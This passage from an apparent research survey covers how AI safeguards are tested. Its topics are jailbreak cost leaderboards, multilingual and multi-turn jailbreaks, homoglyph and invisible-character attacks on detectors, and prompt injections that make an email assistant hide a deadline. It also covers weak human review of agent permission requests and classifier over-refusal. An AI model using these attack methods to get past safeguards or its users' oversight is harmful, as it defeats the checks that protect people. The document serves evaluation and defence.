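The institute also broke GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI first offered Sol to a small vetted group at the US government's request, Mascellino (2026) reported on June 29 in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI's safety document for the launch, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated July 9. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13 and published its results on July 29.

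The institute's jailbreaks came before all of FAR.AI's work on Sol. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of the system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack help in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked over long tasks in which the model used tools and did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and added mitigations before release, so FAR.AI tested a system already strengthened against them.

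FAR.AI's result and the institute's are compatible. FAR.AI claimed only that none of its 1,500 fixed combinations met the 75% threshold. In its announcement, it warns that this is "not a certificate of safety" and limits the $14,000 estimate to finding a jailbreak "in this way". But it also says there that every frontier model has a price to break, and compares $58 with $14,000 as if both were such prices. The $58 is the cost of work FAR.AI did, while the $14,000 is an estimate for one method that failed, and a better method may cost much less. At $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, although that leaves out the years of practice and the tools the institute's team brought.

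Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute needed only hours for some of its attacks on Sol. Differences in skill, access or the definition of a break could explain the gap.

### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. On November 11, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results, for products that had since been superseded.

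Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the cost of a successful attack. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 2.9% would mean an average of about 34 attempts per success, and 6.2% about 16. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because one successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a technique that works on three quarters of a field.

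In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, compared six models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that testers sent each model 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, gave such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

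Each prompt was a single message, so the low rates may not hold in longer conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models, found that GPT-5.4 failed 2.74% of the time on single messages and 24.68% over several turns. A single-message test would have rated Claude Opus 4.5 about equal, at 2.19%, but it failed only 11.16% of the time over several turns.

The 44% matters for prices because an attacker can switch to the most permissive model that is good enough for the task. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first leaderboard, though Gleave says the organisation has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Making Claude or GPT more expensive to break therefore protects the public mainly to the extent that they give more useful help than models that are cheaper to break. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate, so its prices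 are for detailed answers, which may not be useful.

### What identical conditions gain and lose

Using the same requests, attacks and judge for every product removes the differences that made many published success rates impossible to compare. It also lets outsiders check developers' own claims, which usually compare a model only with its predecessor. Even small differences in test conditions can matter. In Cisco's study, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered its failure rate in conversations of several turns by 44.83 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels but first screened Claude and GPT at a medium level. It considers models generally easier to break at lower levels, so this difference probably favoured Grok and Gemini and cannot explain why they did worse.

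FAR.AI sent its attacks directly to the models through each company's API and scored each reply separately. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. Any resulting bans raise an attacker's costs, but the leaderboard doesn't count them. Counting them might make little difference for now, since Gleave considers account bans weak and easy to evade through resellers. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without requiring proof of identity.

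FAR.AI's ranking also leaves out false positives. Gleave says he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was moved to a less capable model because the system treated the question as biology. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's cyber safeguards can also hinder harmless users. Scale AI's scoring method, by contrast, counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

The same answer can be a failure for one user and the intended service for another. Under Scale AI's rules, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. OpenAI makes a similar distinction by account. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, one of which includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity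 Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reported that this model completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's internal test, compared with 1.5% for the standard Sol. For some attackers, the cheapest way to get that help may be to obtain or steal an approved account, and a test of the standard model cannot measure what that would cost.

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has proposed a way to make comparisons fair while accounting for these differences. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each kind of biological risk, including false-positive rates, how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. They would publish a separate assessment for each major way of offering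 a model, since safeguards may differ between access levels. Requirements would become stricter as models become more capable of helping with biological weapons, and developers would reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Vetted researchers could get fuller access, with extra oversight to compensate.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different kinds of attacker, combining test results with evidence about access controls and monitoring. Such a rating could reflect account bans and vetting, which FAR.AI's prices leave out. But someone would have to decide how much a strong ban policy can make up for a weak detector, and so far there are few measurements to base that decision on.

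## Tests in languages other than English

Language is another test condition that can change results, and many researchers test only in English. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded 41,824 runs in which an agent could encounter a planted instruction, and they list as a limitation that every task, attack and judging instruction was in English. The main results in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) come from one detector and one collection of English texts.

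Even test sets that include other languages may have too few examples to measure much. The test portion of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting instructions planted in web pages, has 8,350 injections in English and 16 in Arabic. By the zero-failure formula, a detector that caught all 16 could still miss up to 17% of similar Arabic attacks. The benchmark has 39 Bengali pages but no Bengali injections, so it cannot test whether a detector would catch one.

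### Why English results may not carry over

Safety training uses mostly English text. Researchers call a language low-resource if there is little text in it to train on. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Kiswahili makes up about 0.0095% of the archive and isiXhosa 0.0007%. A model may understand a harmful request in such a language but have seen few examples of refusals in it. Or it may understand so little of the request that it answers with nonsense.

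Tokenisation may add to the problem. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and text in a language that is rare in the training data usually breaks into more and smaller pieces. An attack in that language may then share few patterns with the English attacks a detector learned to recognise.

Translating a test can also distort its results. A clumsy translation can make an attack fail, so the model looks safer than it is. It can also make a detector look better than it is, because machine-translated attacks may contain odd wording that gives them away. *MIPIAD* (2026) warns of this problem in its own English and Bangla results. Tests that use one language per prompt leave out the mixing of languages that is common in many people's writing.

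### Refusals since 2023

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals. Marx and Dunaiski write that this worked about as well as more complex jailbreaks at the time.

Translating harmful requests out of English works much less well as an attack on later models. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 47 requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model did best in English, but with so few requests the differences in harmful answers could be due to chance.

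Multi-turn conversations worked far better. Depending on the model, 53% to 84% drew harmful answers in English and 42% to 71% in Kiswahili. The comparison favours English because the conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English.

Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and carried on the conversations themselves. The average success rate rose from 49% to 62% in isiZulu and from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had made the attacks less successful. But the rate also rose in English, from 73% to 88%, where there was nothing to translate. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people adapting to the model's replies. Skill also varied widely, with success rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranging from 29% to 79%.

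Some newer models are harder to attack in a language other than English. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 363 attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish. Two native speakers translated the prompts and a third checked them. Nine people rated the answers in each language, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success. On text-only prompts, the success rate fell from 17.7% in English to 10.5% in Spanish for GPT-5, and from 55.4% to 33.3% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. It rose from 30.5% to 36.4% for Alibaba's Qwen Omni, which replaced Pixtral as the most vulnerable model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed, from 11.6% to 12.3%.

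The Spanish raters may have been more lenient, but that would tend to lower the rates for all four models, so it does not easily explain why Qwen's rose. The lower Spanish rates for GPT-5 and Pixtral are weaker evidence. Red-teamers wrote the attacks in English, and the translators did not adapt them to Mexican culture. Attackers who worked in Spanish from the start might therefore have done better.

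### The official exercise on chatbots

Government AI institutes have also run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Human reviewers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

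Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable on at least one model. Japanese is not a low-resource language, so scarce training data can't be the whole explanation. On privacy, English scored lower than other languages, about 8 points below the best of them on one model and 14 on the other.

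In the exercise's Cantonese tests, some prompts about misuse no longer described any misuse, because the reviewers judged answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. For example, Canadian copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" had expired in 2016. In Telugu, a question about a private person's parentage drew an incoherent answer that switched into English and discussed an American actress living in Reykjavik. The answer disclosed no private information, but that is weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

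### A jailbreak combined with a change of language

An attacker might hope to gain by combining a working jailbreak with a language in which the model is weaker. Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested this in a small pilot dated September 8. The pilot used a structural jailbreak, which changes the form of the task around a harmful request. An earlier study had tried this attack only on OpenAI's models, so Addagada used two of Google's, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite.

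With 30 requests about general harms, the English attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on Flash-Lite and 89.7% on Flash. Plain requests succeeded at most 3.4% of the time. With 30 requests about financial crime, the attack succeeded 96.7% and 100% of the time, respectively. Addagada then told the models to answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and the success rate was lower than in English in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

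Addagada calculates that chance would produce a result this lopsided about 3 times in 1,000. The calculation treats the twelve comparisons as independent, but each English result is the baseline for three of them, so one unusually high baseline would make all three look like declines. Averaging the three languages for each baseline leaves four comparisons. All four are declines, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16.

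The clearest decline was on financial crime requests to Flash, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic. Even this drop is weak evidence about harmful content in Arabic, because Flash mostly ignored the instruction to answer in Arabic and answered those requests in English. The pilot is decent evidence that asking for output in another language did not strengthen this attack on these two models. All the prompts were in English, so it did not test what happens when the attacker writes in another language.

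### Detectors and false positives

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolate the effect of language more cleanly in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They work at Kontext, a security company, and studied detectors that check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Their test set has 1,220 such actions, each already labelled safe or unsafe. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the action and everything the agent had read unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

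Some detectors give different verdicts on identical inputs, so the two researchers also ran a control that changed only the spacing. They also reworded the requests in English, which affected verdicts less than translation did. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for five of the 19 detectors.

| Detector | Safe actions blocked, English | Change in German | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic | Unsafe actions caught, English | Change in German | Change in Turkish | Change in Amharic |
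|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.8 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −3.1 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 91.8% | −0.9 | −1.4 | +1.7 |

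Medium-sized open models, such as Nemotron 3.5, tended to block more harmless actions when the request was not in English. A test that used only attacks would not have shown this. Some of the smallest models caught fewer attacks in other languages, though Nemotron Nano already missed nearly half of them in English. ShieldAgent, a detector built for agents, blocked fewer harmless actions in every other language than it did in English, and caught about as many attacks.

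Among the nine detectors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the placebo did, and translation into Amharic changed them 4.4 points more often. This is consistent with rarer languages causing more changed verdicts, but Amharic was also the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so script and tokenisation could explain part of the difference.

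Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and also when the researchers removed the user's request. It apparently judged these actions from the rest of the record, which was the same every time. Its consistency across languages therefore doesn't show that it would recognise an attack written in Amharic.

The test set contains only 58 different user requests, and a few of them account for much of the effect. Translating one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish raised the share of actions blocked by TS-Guard, another specialised detector, from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow for this reason. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those requests using language models and translation back into English.

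### Agents

The same network of government institutes tested two agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages. Only one of the two models did better in English, and the team found no consistent pattern across languages.

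Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language, so a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Translation also introduced errors. For example, a name might change in the task but not in the software tool the agent had to use, which made the tool fail. Some of these failures counted against the agent, so a lower pass rate could reflect a broken test as well as a weak safeguard.

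A much smaller study, *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026), avoided some of these problems. It tested one model, Sarvam-105B, on eight scenarios in English, Tamil and Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English. Madhusudhanan checked every prompt by hand and counted an attack as successful only if the output exactly matched the text the attacker wanted. The model completed all 23 harmless control tasks for which a response was available, so it evidently understood this kind of task.

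The planted instructions succeeded in 5 of 16 attempts in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish. The attempts aren't independent, because each scenario appears twice, once with the model's visible reasoning on and once with it off. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 59% for English and 0% to 30% for Tamil. Madhusudhanan says the counts do not support a comparison between languages.

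A second result shows that so few scenarios can mislead. When reasoning was turned on, successful attacks fell from 5 of 12 to 1 of 11 in the first four scenarios but rose from 2 of 12 to 3 of 12 in the next four. The eight scenarios show that this model sometimes obeys planted instructions in all three forms of writing, but they are far too few to estimate how often. Even if none of the eight attacks in Tamil had worked, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 31%.

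### Judges

Automated judges may also be weaker in some languages. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used three methods to score attacks in low-resource languages on three models. Keyword matching gave success rates of 92% to 100%, a trained classifier gave 50% to 80%, and a language model with a detailed rubric gave 0% to 6%. The study does not establish which method is most accurate. One possible cause of the disagreement is that a keyword list of English refusals would count a refusal in another language as a successful attack.

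In the institutes' chatbot exercise, the automated judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The largest of these differences are as big as the safety gaps the exercise was meant to measure, so Vij and colleagues based their safety figures on the human ratings. The judge's most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help.

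Agents were harder to judge. Seah and colleagues found that one automated judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An automated comparison could therefore make Mandarin look less safe than a language in which people had found more failures. Correcting for this requires measuring the judges' error rates separately for each language.

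### Designing a sound test

The threat model should determine who writes the prompts. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) machine-translated English attacks and left the errors in, on the grounds that real attackers would do the same. That is reasonable for attackers who don't speak the language, but testing against fluent attackers requires native speakers to write the prompts and respond to the model as they go.

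Testers also need an English control with the same harmful goals, number of attempts and product version. Writing the attacks separately in each language, including English, would avoid favouring the language they were first developed in. Harmless tasks in every language would show whether the model understands the language and how often the safeguards block legitimate requests.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by having language models generate prompts directly in 13 language settings, guided by local regulations. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the automated labels 81.6% of the time on average, leaving enough disagreement to obscure small differences between detectors. The languages are mostly European and East Asian, plus Arabic and Turkish, so the benchmark does not cover Amharic or Telugu.

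Testers need to report missed attacks and false positives separately for each language. A detector that misses 2% of attacks in nine languages and 60% in a tenth has an average miss rate of only 7.8%. A developer's list of supported languages can't replace these results, because it doesn't give a detector's error rates in each language. A model may also be used in languages that aren't on the list. One of the models that judged agents in nine languages officially supported only English.

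English test results alone cannot establish whether a system is more or less safe in an untested language. Extending them to another language requires evidence, just as extending results from test prompts to real attacks does. This matters even to a company whose customers all write in English, because an attacker with a translation tool can use Amharic if the company's chatbot accepts it.

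## Tests with people: whether they notice an attack, and what safeguards do to ordinary users

In most of the tests described so far, people only write attacks or judge answers. These tests don't measure whether a reader would notice that someone had altered a text, whether the altered text still means the same thing, how safeguards affect ordinary users, or whether a successful attack gives the attacker anything usable.

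### When it matters whether anyone notices

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so it doesn't matter how strange the prompt looks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the similar example of a pirated PDF. The people who download it may know the uploader altered it, but don't care as long as it reads the same.

Whether people notice an attack matters when it has to get past a person, such as someone who pastes planted text into a chatbot, forwards an email to an assistant or approves an agent's next step. It also matters for phishing and fake news, which have to evade a detector and then convince a reader.

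If an agent fetches a web page by itself, the user may not see the planted text or the damage it causes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a scenario from a public competition in which a planted instruction makes an email assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, which looks ordinary to the user.

### Changes that a screen does not show

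Computers store text as numeric codes, and a detector works from the codes while a person sees only what the screen displays. Some codes display nothing, and some letters from different alphabets look alike but have different codes. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used these differences to attack translation systems, toxicity detectors and other language software. On 250 toxic sentences, the changes reduced the performance of an IBM toxicity detector by up to 75%.

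The study describes the changes as imperceptible but had no human participants. That hardly matters for characters that don't display at all, because anyone can check what a given program shows on screen. Testing whether readers miss a look-alike letter does require participants, and the result may depend on the font. How the text is transferred also matters, because most systems don't copy deleted characters to the clipboard, so a victim who copies and pastes the text would not pass on an attack hidden that way.

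Boucher and colleagues also tried a defence that gives the software roughly what a person would see, by turning the text into a picture and reading it back with character recognition. The defence stopped every attack that used hidden, reordered or deleted characters, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%.

Hackett and colleagues didn't test their claim that people would miss some of the alterations. The claim is plausible for characters a screen doesn't display, but it would be doubtful for swapped words, which readers often spot.

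### Changes that readers can see

Morris and colleagues used film reviews to test whether people notice an attack. An automated attack had replaced words with supposed synonyms until a classifier mistook a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a mix of altered and original sentences and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They flagged 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals.

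A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), got similar results. Its 378 participants read short reviews, some of them altered by nine word-swapping attacks. They flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They also flagged 61.5% of the texts altered by the attack that Morris and colleagues had tested, which was one of the nine.

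These rates probably overstate what a victim would notice. Participants knew that some texts were altered, and in both studies about half the texts were. If only 1 message in 1,000 were altered, even a reader who stayed just as alert would flag about 60 of the 100 altered messages in every 100,000, along with about 21,400 unaltered ones. Only about 1 suspicion in 360 would be right, and most people would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

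Readers may also have been reacting to clumsy writing. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers flagged 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, close to the rate for unaltered texts. The attacks dated from around 2020 and swapped words one at a time. A current language model could rewrite a whole sentence fluently, and neither study shows whether readers would notice such a change.

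### Whether the altered text still means the same

A detector is right to label an altered prompt benign if the prompt no longer asks for anything harmful, but a test with a fixed set of attacks counts that as a miss. The same problem affects the film reviews. One attack changed "riveting" to "baffling", and the classifier then rated the review as negative, as many readers would.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether text altered by an attack preserved its original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two well-known attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below the team's minimum of 4. The team then restricted the first attack to very close synonyms and prevented it from introducing grammatical errors. Its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. The altered texts also became harder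 to spot. Readers classified 58.8% of the sentences correctly, down from 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The wording of a question affects how people judge altered text. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Software is a poor substitute for human judges. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people said the alterations had introduced errors in 40.6%.

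Dyrmishi and colleagues measured meaning more indirectly, by asking readers whether each review was positive or negative. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts. They conclude that people would put the other 28% in a different class, but readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. The rate also varied widely between attacks. For two, readers chose the original label 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance, while the results for four others did not differ significantly from those for the unaltered reviews. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which also used human judgements, found that most of the attacks it tested fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural text and failed to preserve the original label.

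Attacks on pictures can also change what people see in them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,629 small photographs that the team's best classifier got wrong after an attack slightly changed the pixels. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The team judged 727 of them (28%) invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in the original label, and some seemed to show something else. Excluding these raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

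The three people also labelled the unaltered photographs, a useful control because the images are tiny and hard to make out even unaltered. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions. All three belonged to the research team, and the count of 727 depends on the team's validity rule, which required two correct labels out of four, or one from a person who felt confident. The study is good evidence that some apparent successes are spurious, but the 28% could change with other raters or another rule.

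Whether a test of an AI safeguard needs human participants depends on the threat model. A phishing email has to make sense to a person, so testers need people to read it. If the attack is an instruction planted for a model, testers can check whether the model understands it by switching off the detector and seeing if the model still follows the instruction.

### How to test whether people notice

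A sound test would give people an ordinary task, such as sorting email, without telling them to look for tampering. It would randomly assign each person an altered or unaltered version of the same text, and whoever scored the responses would not know which version each person had received. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web pages, similarly hid its purpose from participants while they did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent.

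Testers should show the text in the program and on the kind of device that victims would use, since a change that is invisible in a phone's mail app may show up as an odd symbol elsewhere. They also need to report both the hit rate (the share of altered texts that people flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unaltered texts that people flag). Showing each person only one altered text requires more participants, but it avoids the problem that people who spot one alteration start looking for others.

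### Whether people read approval requests

Many agents ask the user before doing something consequential, which makes the user the last safeguard. Earlier research on warnings gives little reason for confidence in that safeguard. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that few people read or understand app permission screens at installation, that people accept consent dialogs that look familiar, and that a warning's effect depends heavily on its design.

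In August 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a large experiment on whether people notice an attack, along with its tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode. An outside vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto Mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

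The experiment tested people who were not looking for an attack, and each person provided one independent trial, so the low detection rate is hard to dismiss. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and gives no false-alarm rates from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Another possible explanation is that the people who got through 50 requests had clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing when each person sees the dangerous command would help separate the two explanations.

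Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to some decisions than to others.

Better information may help people spot unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each review 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked fine in isolation. For example, a user might let an agent send summary totals to an auditor but forbid it to send the underlying records. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps show that it copied the records into that file. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

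| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

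Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the shortest request and the fullest, and most of the drop came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower in the last row than in the one before it, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each row represents only 20 people, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

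The extra detail also made people refuse more harmless requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are unsafe. At the rates in the table, users who saw the short description would approve 55 unsafe requests and refuse 825 harmless ones. Users who saw the reorganised version would approve 24 unsafe requests, refuse about 1,400 harmless ones, and take twice as long over each decision.

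Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. They knew that their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's experiment was closer to everyday use because it placed one dangerous command among many routine ones. The volunteers also saw accurate descriptions of what each action would do. In practice, the monitor would have to supply that information. When Hossain and colleagues tested it, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would never have seen some of them.

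Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both).

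People who review carefully can still misjudge how well they did. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. Testers therefore can't use a person's confidence or number of checks as a substitute for planting a known problem and seeing whether the person finds it. Improving the display can increase overconfidence. According to Hossain and colleagues, the interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them more false confidence.

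### False positives in use

Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block by Auto Mode's classifier. The company calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". This figure can't show that legitimate tasks weren't slowed unless someone checks what the classifier blocked.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of Auto Mode on constructed scenarios rather than real traffic. The testers varied how clear the user's instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. A language model, with human verification, judged whether each of 253 actions should be allowed. Auto Mode blocked 22 of the 111 actions it should have allowed (19.8%) and 27 of the 142 it should have stopped (19.0%). Because these rates were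 nearly equal, a block in these scenarios was no evidence that an action was out of bounds.

That is far from the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the stress test covered agents that went beyond what an often vague instruction allowed, which is harder to judge. The stress test also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither figure measures the false-positive rate in everyday use.

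A low average rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. Anthropic's detectors for Claude, described near the start, flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal over a month of real traffic. Suppose that 1% of queries came from people doing legitimate security or medical work, and that all the refusals were among those queries. These people would have 1 query in 20 refused, and no one else would have any refused. The refusals are probably less concentrated than that, but the average doesn't show how much less. To find out, developers could sample refused requests from each field and have specialists judge which ones were legitimate, then check whether those users rephrased the request, gave up or switched to a less protected product.

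If a developer can tolerate the risk, it can run a new detector for a while without blocking anything and record its classifications. Specialists can then check those classifications before the detector blocks any answers to users.

Interruptions can also make a product less secure, because users find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A test that measures only how well people review requests will miss users who have switched the requests off or automated their approval.

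### What an attacker gains

A jailbreak test usually ends when the model produces forbidden text. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too early to stop, because the text may not help anyone do harm. A novice might be unable to follow it, or might have found the same information with a search engine. They note that red-team reports rarely compare the model with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools, so they can't show how much extra help the model gives.

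Even checks that go a little further, such as Anthropic's comparison of each answer with one from an unprotected model, measure the quality of the text, not what a person could do with it. This limitation matters less for prompt injection, because the hijacked action is itself the harm.

To measure the gain, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a controlled trial with at least three conditions. In one, people attempt a task with web search and other ordinary tools. In another, the AI attempts it alone. In the third, people attempt it with the AI's help. The main measure is a ratio they call harmful capability uplift:

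U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

If 10% of people complete the task without AI and 50% with it, U is 5. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

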